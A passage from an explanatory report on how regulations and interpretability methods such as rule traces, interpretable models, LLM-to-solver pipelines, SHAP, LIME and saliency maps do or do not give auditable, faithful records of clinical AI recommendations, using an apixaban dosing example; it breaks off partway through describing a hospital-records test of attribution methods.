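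Under the time-critical rule, software for the breathless man in the emergency department would probably count as a device, so somebody outside the company would examine it before sale. That is sensible, because his doctor has little time to check it. But if he died of a clot, investigators would have no special right to a stored account of why the system had ranked pneumonia first.

### The label for predictive tools, and its removal

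A second US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the certification criteria for the electronic health record systems in which much of this software runs. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programme for exchanging health data.

ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that, from January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These included the tool's developer and funder, intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation process, performance, and arrangements for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

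The attributes describe the system as a whole, so they are the same for every patient. A hospital could learn from them that a developer had trained the apixaban system on few patients over 80, or had never tested it outside one health system, but not that a referral note had determined one woman's dose. HTI-1 therefore gave hospitals something to check a vendor's claims against, but did little to improve faithfulness or the record of an individual recommendation.

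In December 2025, ONC proposed a package called HTI-5 that would remove the source attributes. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC dropped many of its other proposals, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but it went ahead with the change to decision support. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the final rule deleted support for source attributes, users' ability to see and modify them, and the risk-management duties.

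HTI-5 is final, but as of early December 2026 its decision-support change has not yet taken effect. ONC released the rule on 26 October and published it in the Federal Register on 28 October. The decision-support change applies from 28 December, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

National Law Review reports that one of ONC's reasons for the change was that developers had found most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is a fair reason not to show 31 attributes to a doctor who has a minute to choose a dose, but it is a poor reason to withhold them from the hospital committee that decides whether to buy the product. The committee can still ask for the information in a contract, though a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a large one. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes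 Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that the change moves the work of vetting AI onto them, and adds that ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule.

ONC had also proposed to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but it kept them. They include a requirement for a tamper-resistant log of actions on patients' records. Such a log can show who opened the apixaban patient's chart and who changed her weight, but it need not contain the recommendation or the reasons shown on the screen.

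### European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. European law has no equivalent of Criterion 4, so a vendor cannot exempt its software from the regulation by making the basis of its recommendations easy to review.

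That classification determines how the EU's AI Act applies. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require a notified body to assess it. A device that the manufacturer may certify without a notified body is not high-risk by this route, but most software that recommends diagnoses or doses would be high-risk. MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board, explains how the Act and the device rules apply together.

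#### Logs, interpretation and oversight

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and monitor its use. This requirement improves on the US exemption because the apixaban system would have to keep some record of its operation.

But the Act does not specify what a medical log must contain. It lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list for clinical software could have included the patient data, the model version, the recommendation and the displayed reasons. Without one, a vendor might record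 only that the system returned a dose at 10:42 and argue that this was enough for monitoring. Article 12 also does not expressly require logs to resist later alteration.

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover its accuracy, known risks and limitations. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of that qualification, a manufacturer whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe, although it must still make the output interpretable.

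Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest target, since a doctor may know that people over-rely on software and still accept the 2.5 mg dose. The Act does not set a share of planted errors that clinicians must catch, as the usability test proposed above does.

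Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to competent people and to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, though other EU or national law may set a different one. Six months is short for medicine. If the apixaban patient had a stroke eight months after the recommendation and her family sued a year later, a hospital that had kept the logs only for the minimum period would have no logs to produce. Medical records must often be kept much longer, but this helps only if the logs count as part of the record.

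#### When the duties apply

The EU postponed these duties before they applied to medical devices. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It delayed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation. The original Act placed medical devices in this second group.

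How the AI Act will apply to medical devices is less settled than the dates. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to another part of the Act's product list, as part of a separate revision of the device regulations. Articles 12 to 14 would then no longer bind device manufacturers directly, and the Commission would introduce comparable requirements through device law. This proposal matters more to vendors than the postponement, and they should check the current consolidated text before designing their logs around the AI Act.

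#### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This seems to be what the apixaban patient's family would want.

The right to an explanation applies only to systems listed in Annex III. It does not cover the woman who received half her labelled dose, because ordinary diagnostic and dosing software is classed as high-risk for being a medical device, not through that list. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so someone whom software had wrongly placed at the back of the queue might have a claim to an explanation.

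The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. Case C-203/22 concerned an Austrian customer who asked for this information when a mobile phone company refused her a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was owed an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

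The words "actually applied" bring this ruling closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in FDA's guidance. The Court's suggestion also amounts to reporting a perturbation test. If the family asked what dose the system would have recommended at 63 kg, a vendor that consulted the label would wrongly answer 5 mg. It would have to rerun the software to learn that the answer was still 2.5 mg.

The ruling will seldom apply to clinical decision support, however, because this right to information concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and in clinical decision support a doctor decides. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. A patient might argue the same about a hospital where doctors almost always accept the software's dose. It is uncertain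 whether that argument would succeed, so designers of medical record systems should not assume either outcome.

### United Kingdom

In England, software that counts as a medical device needs the appropriate marking under UK device law. The National Health Service (NHS) in England also has two mandatory clinical-safety standards for health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software. The EU AI Act does not apply in England, and the ruling in C-203/22 does not bind English courts.

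The two standards follow the same method. Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The team lists the ways the software could harm patients, estimates the severity and likelihood of each, and decides how to reduce the risk. It records the results in a hazard log and argues in a clinical safety case report that the product is acceptably safe. The team continues this work after launch, as the product changes and incidents are reported.

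For the apixaban system, a good hazard log might contain the entry "system repeats an old dose from a letter". The listed harm would be a stroke or a bleed, and one control might be to show the current weight and the label's cutoff beside every dose. Writing the log is valuable because the team has to consider the failure before it harms a patient. But the team must first imagine that failure or discover it through testing, and the standards do not prescribe a test of whether the displayed reasons are faithful. Unlike the logs in the AI Act, a hazard log records what might go wrong with the product and does not record what the system told a particular doctor on a given occasion.

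The Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF), proposed in 2025, would fill some of this gap without changing how organisations comply. It adds five checkpoints to the existing process. The team would examine the model's overall behaviour when identifying hazards, review explanations of individual cases during verification, and assess during evaluation whether clinicians can use them. The team would also use traceable decision pathways to support risk control and, after launch, watch for changes in the explanations.

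Checking individual cases before launch is a sensible addition and might have revealed that the apixaban system followed old letters. But the proposal relies on feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME, which score each input's share in a prediction, and on heat maps for images. A heat map can look plausible but misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. If a safety officer adds such a map to the safety case, the hazard may look better controlled than it is. The framework would be stronger if each checkpoint also required a perturbation test. The framework is still a proposal, based on a comparison of regulatory texts, and the NHS standards do not require it.

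### The rules against the eight requirements

The table covers Criterion 4 as FDA interprets it, the HTI-1 attributes that lapse on 28 December 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems as adopted, the GDPR right as the Court interpreted it in C-203/22, and the two NHS standards. "Product only" means the rule yields information about the software in general but not about the individual recommendation.

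| Requirement | FDA Criterion 4 | HTI-1 attributes | EU AI Act | GDPR after C-203/22 | DCB0129 and DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneity | No | No | Automatic event logs, but no duty to save the reasons | No; the explanation comes on request | No |
| Integrity | No | No; a separate criterion protects the log of actions on charts | Not express for logs | General duty to keep personal data secure | No |
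| Recorded inputs | Identifies inputs and flags missing values; no duty to store them | Product only | Not specified for medical logs | Access to personal data still held | No |
| Recorded versions | Date or version of cited sources | Product only | Product only, in the technical documentation | No | Product only, through updates to the safety case |
| Support for each step | Largely, if the output matches patient data to named sources | No | No | No | No |
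| Faithfulness | No test | No | No test | Closest: the principles "actually applied" | No test; ECSF would add explanations |
| Independent verification | The clinician can check the medical reasons | Users can read the validation results | Notified bodies and authorities can examine the system | A regulator or court can see disputed secrets | The deploying organisation reviews the manufacturer's safety case |
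| Usability in the time available | Excludes time-critical uses; testing in some cases | Plain language, no test | Interpretable output, no set rate of error detection | Intelligible to the person affected | Only if the team lists misreading as a hazard |

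## Can rule-based and interpretable models supply such a record?

A program that applies written rules can print the ones it applied, as medical software already could in the 1970s. For the apixaban dose, that printout gives an auditor most of what she needs. But someone must first turn the patient's chart and the medical literature into a form the rules can use, which is the difficult part.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

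MYCIN was a 1970s program that identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended drugs. It used backward chaining to apply if-then rules that its developers had collected from specialists. *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the procedure. The program starts with a question, such as which organism is causing the infection. If its data doesn't contain the answer, it searches for a rule whose conclusion would supply one, and each condition of that rule becomes a new question. When no rule applies, the program prompts the doctor for the answer.

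*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks the doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient caught it outside hospital, there is strong evidence (rated 0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next rule in the chain, which uses the family to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction, showing where an earlier finding came from. For the oxygen result, MYCIN cites rule 27, and for the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

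MYCIN could answer questions about its reasoning because it recorded each consultation as a tree while it ran. Each entry held a goal, the rules tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. The developers had built every rule from a library of 60 components with English templates, so the program could translate the rules it had run instead of composing a separate account. Its answers were faithful because they showed the rules that had produced the conclusion.

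*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 article, describes what went wrong when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this medical reason, so it could print the rule but not explain it. Clancey found that physicians, too, often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

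The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. A doctor treating a seven-year-old for a life-threatening infection might reasonably accept stained teeth, but only if she knows that the rule exists to protect teeth.

Clancey found other gaps that a reader of the trace could easily miss. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, so the sequence of its questions did not necessarily reflect any medical strategy. Some rules also included conditions for convenience. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics. A student might have taken age as evidence about the infection.

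A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) saw the missing reasons as a record of why someone had written a rule, which helps people interpret and improve it later. He no longer thought they would prove the rule correct. An auditor who wants to know whether a rule is right still has to look up its source.

### Rules in current hospital software

Hospitals still use rules of this kind, and standards bodies have tried to make them portable. Arden Syntax, an early standard, puts each decision in a small module triggered by a clinical event, such as a new laboratory result. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, note that the standard lacked support for shared data models. A module that needed the patient's weight therefore had to be adapted to each hospital's database.

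Clinical Quality Language (CQL), from the standards organisation HL7, addresses much of this problem. Authors write logic such as "most recent weight" in a form people can read, and software converts it into one computers can run. CQL works with several data models, including FHIR, HL7's format for exchanging health records. FHIR has a decision-support module, and a companion standard called CDS Hooks lets a record system request advice at a set moment, such as when a doctor starts a prescription.

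An executable guideline encodes the recommendations of a whole guideline, often as decision trees. *MedGuideX* (2026) writes each recommendation as a function Y = f(X), where X is the patient's data and Y is the recommended action. Running the function on one patient traces a path through the tree, which an auditor would want to keep because it contains the conditions that selected the action. *MedGuideX* uses such paths to train a language model to reason in the same way, but this loses the guarantee that the recorded path selected the action, because a trained model may not follow the path it writes down.

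These standards make a trace possible but don't ensure that anyone saves it. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* finds no traceability of individual decisions in Arden Syntax and only limited traceability in CQL and FHIR. The paper promotes a rival language, so its ratings may be harsh, but it gives an example of a complete record. Its system sorts genetic variants with an ordered list of tests, and the first test that a variant meets decides the outcome. The printed trace for one variant shows thirteen tests that did not apply and the fourteenth, which decided the outcome.

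### The apixaban trace

Suppose the apixaban vendor replaced its language model with a rule engine that encodes the drug's label. The engine would produce the following trace for the 82-year-old patient, before and after the nurse corrects her recorded weight.

| Step | Test or calculation | Weight recorded as 58 kg | Weight corrected to 63 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug is for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation | True | True |
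| 2 | Patient takes an interacting drug with its own dose reduction | False | False |
| 3 | Age is 80 or over | 82: true | 82: true |
| 4 | Most recent weight is 60 kg or less | 58: true | 63: false |
| 5 | Most recent creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.1: false | 1.1: false |
| 6 | Number of true results in steps 3 to 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | That number is 2 or more | True | False |
| 8 | Dose | 2.5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily |

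Correcting the weight changes step 4 and therefore the dose. The referral note is absent from the record because no rule uses it. An auditor can confirm this by reading the rules, without the reruns that the language model required.

The engine can still be wrong. A programmer chose to use the "most recent" weight in step 4, and an engine that used the first weight of the admission would recommend 2.5 mg even after the correction. Its trace would accurately record a bad rule, and a reader could spot the error if the trace included the date of each weight.

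| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneity | Pass, if saved | The engine produces the trace as it runs, but the vendor must store it before the doctor responds |
| Integrity | Not supplied | An administrator can edit a stored trace like any other file |
| Recorded inputs | Partial | The trace lists the values used, but not their origin or the older weight that the engine passed over |
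| Recorded versions | Easy to meet | The rules are short enough for the vendor to store a copy with every trace |
| Support for each step | Pass | A reader can match each test to the chart and the label |
| Faithfulness | Pass | These tests produced the dose, and changing the weight has the effect that the trace implies |
| Independent verification | Pass | An outsider can redo the calculation by hand |
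| Usability in the time available | Likely | The trace has eight short lines, though only a trial with planted errors would settle it |

### Statistical models that people can read

Rules suit decisions that a label or guideline has already settled. To estimate a risk, developers can still choose a model simple enough to read.

A point score is the simplest kind. Doctors use the Wells score to estimate the likelihood of a blood clot in the lung. It gives 1.5 points for surgery in the previous four weeks and 3 points if the doctor thinks a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis. A total above 4 means that a clot is likely. The man who became breathless three weeks after his knee replacement gets 1.5 points for the operation. If he has none of the score's other features and his doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis, his total is 4.5, so he is in the "likely" group. If the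 triage nurse's "?pneumonia" has persuaded her that pneumonia is more likely, his total is only 1.5. Anyone can check the addition, but the 3 points depend on the doctor's opinion.

A generalised additive model allows more detail than logistic regression by replacing each input's fixed weight with a curve: z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). The curve for age might stay flat until 65 and then climb steeply. A doctor can look up how much a patient's age contributed to z and see how z would change if the patient were younger.

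The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. Her main argument is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. A doctor also cannot tell which patients a mostly accurate explanation gets wrong.

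Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least where the inputs are well-defined measurements. The evidence mostly supports her. A 2019 review of 71 clinical prediction studies by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues found that machine learning did no better on average than logistic regression in comparisons at low risk of bias. Rich Caruana and colleagues found in 2015 that additive models predicted deaths from pneumonia about as well as random forests, which combine many decision trees. This evidence concerns tables of patient data and does not carry over to scans or free text.

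Caruana's team also showed why a visible coefficient is not a clinical reason. Their model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more intensively and more of them had survived. The asthma term accurately showed how the model calculated risk, but a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed care. The researchers caught the problem because they could see the term and knew enough medicine to distrust it.

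### A language model that feeds a solver

Rule engines need structured inputs, but patient charts are mostly prose. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to translate the text into logic, then pass the result to a solver, a program that derives conclusions from a set of logical statements. *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to diagnosis.

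Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used a language model to translate cancer guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) into rules that a solver can execute. One rule is to offer a particular CT scan of the pancreas to any patient with obstructive jaundice. The language model also reads a description of the patient and lists the relevant facts. The solver applies the rules to these facts to produce recommendations, and a reader can trace each one back to a rule.

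The solver guarantees only that the recommendation follows from the rules and facts it receives, so it cannot detect a mistranslation. If the model extracts the old weight of 58 kg from the apixaban patient's chart, the solver will derive 2.5 mg without a logical error. If the model records the triage nurse's "?pneumonia" as the fact that the man has pneumonia, the solver will treat a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one.

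#### What the solver adds

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of using a solver to match lung cancer patients to the right treatment scenario in a guideline. It compared coded rules with language models that received the same patient facts and correct disease stage. The rules agreed with the scenario taken from clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the best language-model set-up and 58.3% when the model was asked to reason step by step.

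Another experiment kept the rules the same but used worse inputs. The rules selected the right scenario in 67.0% of cases when the full system prepared the inputs, but in only 24.7% when the inputs were a free-text patient summary and a disease stage predicted by the model. The experiments used language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so the gap between rules and models may be narrower with larger models. Even with better models, the rules would still depend on the quality of their inputs.

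In this system, a language model also writes the final treatment plan after the rules have chosen the scenario, so an auditor has to check the text both before and after the verified step.

#### How often the translation is wrong

Three groups checked translations directly.

| Source | What the model translated | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Du | 565 drug recommendations from Chinese guidelines | One of the authors | 80.1% exactly right |
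| Gupta and colleagues | NICE lung cancer guideline | Three clinicians | 54.8% completely correct |
| Singh and colleagues | 100 translations from chest X-ray reports | Formal verification experts | No errors found |

The X-ray result comes from *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026). The task was easier because the model only had to mark whether each finding on a fixed list was present. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

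Over half of the errors that Xie and Du found came from lost context. A recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) might become a rule that never mentions diabetes and so applies to everyone. Other rules changed the strength of the advice, turning "should be considered" into a recommendation. Gupta and colleagues found similar omissions, including rules that dropped the word "urgent". These errors are hard to notice because the rules still look sensible.

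Gupta and colleagues also ran their pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions. About 89% of the system's recommendations were correct, but it made only 77% of the recommendations it should have made. Most of these errors came from patient facts that the model had missed or added, and fewer came from the rules.

Mistakes in translating a guideline are easier to manage than mistakes in reading a chart. Clinicians can review the rules once, before release, as Gupta's reviewers did with the original text, the coded rule and a plain-English version side by side, but a chart has to be translated again for every patient. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026) has a language model check each extracted fact against the note, which may catch some errors but adds another unverified judgment. For a decision with few inputs, it would be safer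 to show the doctor each extracted fact beside the line it came from. She could check the apixaban patient's age, weight and creatinine in seconds.

#### When a fact is missing

Solvers also differ in how they treat unrecorded facts, and Gupta's treats them as false. Suppose the apixaban patient weighs 63 kg and nobody has measured her creatinine. A system built this way would treat "creatinine is 1.5 or more" as false and recommend 5 mg, although a high result would have reduced the dose.

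*Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem. Its solver declares a patient eligible for a trial unless it finds a contradiction, so a missing fact can make an ineligible patient look eligible. To reduce this risk, the language model infers what the record implies. From a note that a man walks independently and shops for himself, it infers that he has little disability, which rules him out of a trial for severely disabled patients. That inference is reasonable, but nobody wrote it in the chart, so an auditable record would have to label it as the model's own. For the apixaban dose, the engine should report that the creatinine is missing and recommend no dose until someone measures it.

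### A pathway that may come after the prediction

*A Reasoning Pathway Explanation Framework for Clinical AI* uses a 34-node cardiology graph to connect a patient's risk factors, through the biology of the disease, to a predicted heart attack. Such a chain of medical steps can look like a rule trace without being one, but it supplies the kind of medical reason that Clancey found missing from MYCIN.

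But the paper describes an engine that "maps AI predictions to" these pathways. The prediction therefore seems to come first, and the engine then finds a route through the graph that fits it. If so, the pathway is a post-hoc explanation, and removing a node from the graph would change the explanation but not the prediction.

The evaluation doesn't establish whether the pathways show how the model reached its predictions. Three physicians rated 11 cases and gave a deliberately flawed pathway 2.13 out of 5, against 3.92 for the genuine ones. They could evidently recognise poor medical reasoning, but their ratings measure plausibility. The score for consistency between pathway and prediction averaged 0.85, so the two usually match, but this doesn't show that one produced the other. A vendor could still offer these pathways as checkable justifications.

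### Where rules run out

A rule-based system covers only the guidance that someone has written as rules. Gupta and colleagues could not translate into a rule the statement that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to PET-CT scans, because it concerns the health service and not a patient. Their system also did not capture the order of steps in the advice to scan the pancreas before draining the bile duct. A rule engine could not produce the breathless man's differential diagnosis either, because no guideline ranks all the possible causes.

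The rules also need upkeep. NICE published its guideline on recognising suspected cancer in 2015 and was still updating it in 2026. After each change, someone has to find the affected rules, rewrite them and test them. According to Xie and Du, translating guidelines into CQL already takes a great deal of expert labour. Language models could produce the first draft, but at the error rates above, clinicians would still have to review every rule.

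Guidelines also conflict, mostly in patients with more than one disease. Xie and Du compared rules from 12 guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the kidneys. They found 37 pairs of rules that gave opposing advice for exactly the same patients, and 2,442 pairs that conflicted only when a patient met the conditions of both. For example, one rule might recommend the drug for kidney disease while another advises against it for low blood pressure. A solver can find the conflict and show both rules, but a clinician has to decide which risk matters more for the patient.

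Rule-based models are most limited when the input is an image. The solver that Singh and colleagues use receives a text description of the X-ray, not the X-ray itself. The description might include "blunted costophrenic angle", meaning that the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs has filled in, and the solver derives from this a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. If the image model reports a blunted angle that isn't there, the solver will apply its rules correctly and still derive an effusion that the patient doesn't have. Singh and colleagues leave it to the radiologist to check the image model's findings.

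## Can feature scores and heat maps supply it?

Developers cannot write rules that interpret scans, so they use neural networks for images, and they often use complex models for risk scores too. They usually explain these models with feature attribution methods such as SHAP, LIME and heat maps. The scores can help people find faults in a model, but they do not form a chain of reasoning, and they can misrepresent what the model did for a single patient.

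### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a popular method for tables of patient data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, describes it as often considered the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. It borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the risk for a baseline patient. The score for input i is:

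φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is any group of them that leaves out input i. The term f(S) is the model's prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest have baseline values. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input i switches from its baseline value to the patient's. That change can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the formula averages it over every order in which the inputs could switch.

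Take an invented model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses only age and blood lactate, which often rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The patient is 80 and has a lactate of 4 mmol/L, and the baseline is a 50-year-old with a lactate of 1. The model gives these risks:

| | Age 50 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Lactate 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

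If lactate switches first, the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20. If it switches after age, the risk rises from 0.15 to 0.50, a change of 0.35. Lactate's score is the average of these two changes, 0.275. Age adds 0.05 if it switches first and 0.20 if it switches second, so its score is 0.125. The two scores sum to 0.40, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.50.

Testing every combination of inputs takes four runs of the model for two inputs and more than a million for twenty, so the software usually samples the combinations or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model.

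#### Changing the baseline

The scores depend on whom the software compares the patient with.

| Baseline patient | Baseline risk | Score for lactate | Score for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 50, lactate 1 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| Age 80, lactate 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Age 50, lactate 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model, the patient and her predicted risk are the same in every row. Lactate matters most in the first two rows and not at all in the third. All three rows are correct, but each compares her with a different baseline, so a chart of scores means little without a stated baseline. Most software compares the patient with an average over some population, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that this "average" patient may not resemble a typical clinical case.

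#### What an exact score still hides

If the laboratory then reports that the lactate was really 1, the risk falls from 0.50 to 0.15. A doctor who had seen the first row's score of 0.275 might have expected it to fall only to 0.225. The drop is larger because high lactate and old age together raise the risk by 0.15 more than their separate effects would. SHAP splits that extra 0.15 equally between their two scores, and the chart does not show that it exists.

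The arithmetic is exact, but the score does not predict the result of a simple perturbation test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a more general proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can combine linearity, scores that add up to the change in the prediction, and a form of faithfulness.

### LIME and heat maps

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the patient, and uses the sum's weights as feature scores. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can give the same patient different scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives this as one reason to prefer SHAP.

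For images, the scores become a heat map, or saliency map. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network, where each cell covers a block of pixels, so it produces smooth blobs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual scan. Its maps therefore depend on the baseline, as SHAP scores do.

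### What the scores leave out

A doctor might reason that the sepsis patient has a fever and probably an infection, that her high lactate suggests her tissues are short of oxygen, and that she therefore needs antibiotics and fluids now. SHAP returns "lactate +0.275, age +0.125". That output has no steps, and it has no order because the formula averages over every order of the features. It also includes no medical source for the claim that lactate matters in sepsis.

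A heat map does not show the steps either, as *CheXplain* noted. It could highlight the patch on the breathless man's lung without showing whether the classifier treated it as pneumonia or as damage from a clot.

*To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may also mistake correlations for causes. The model may use lactate to recognise sepsis, but lowering lactate would not by itself cure the infection.

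The table assumes that a vendor displays SHAP scores or a heat map beside each prediction.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneity | Possible | The software can calculate and save the scores with the prediction, but it can also produce them months later |
| Integrity | Not supplied | Someone can replace a saved chart or image like any other file |
| Recorded inputs | Partial | The chart may list values, but not where they came from or which older values they replaced |
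| Recorded versions | Not supplied | The vendor must store the model, and also the attribution method, its settings and its baseline |
| Support for each step | Fail | There are no steps, and the scores cite no medical source |
| Faithfulness | Varies | It depends on the method and the model, and the vendor has to test it |
| Independent verification | Partial | An outsider with the model and the settings can recalculate the scores, but cannot check them against the chart or a guideline |
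| Usability in the time available | Unproven | A doctor can take in a chart or heat map quickly, but may not notice an error in it |

### Testing whether the scores reflect the model

If a heat map explains a classifier, it should change when the classifier's learned weights are replaced with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on networks that recognise everyday objects, clothing and handwritten digits, randomising the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed even when every weight was random.

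The Integrated Gradients scores changed greatly, with positive and negative values scrambled, but a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird in the map.

In a second test, the team shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a digit. The team also showed that an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, can produce strikingly similar pictures. A radiologist could therefore see a convincing map from a network that had learned nothing about disease.

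*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. When pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but not the warning about judging maps by eye.

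#### A test on hospital records

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on medical data, which Adebayo and colleagues did not use. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database. The researchers trained three networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They then removed the inputs that each method rated as important, which should change the prediction if the ratings are right. In a separate test, they removed the inputs rated as irrelevant, which should not change it. For comparison, they gave the inputs random scores.

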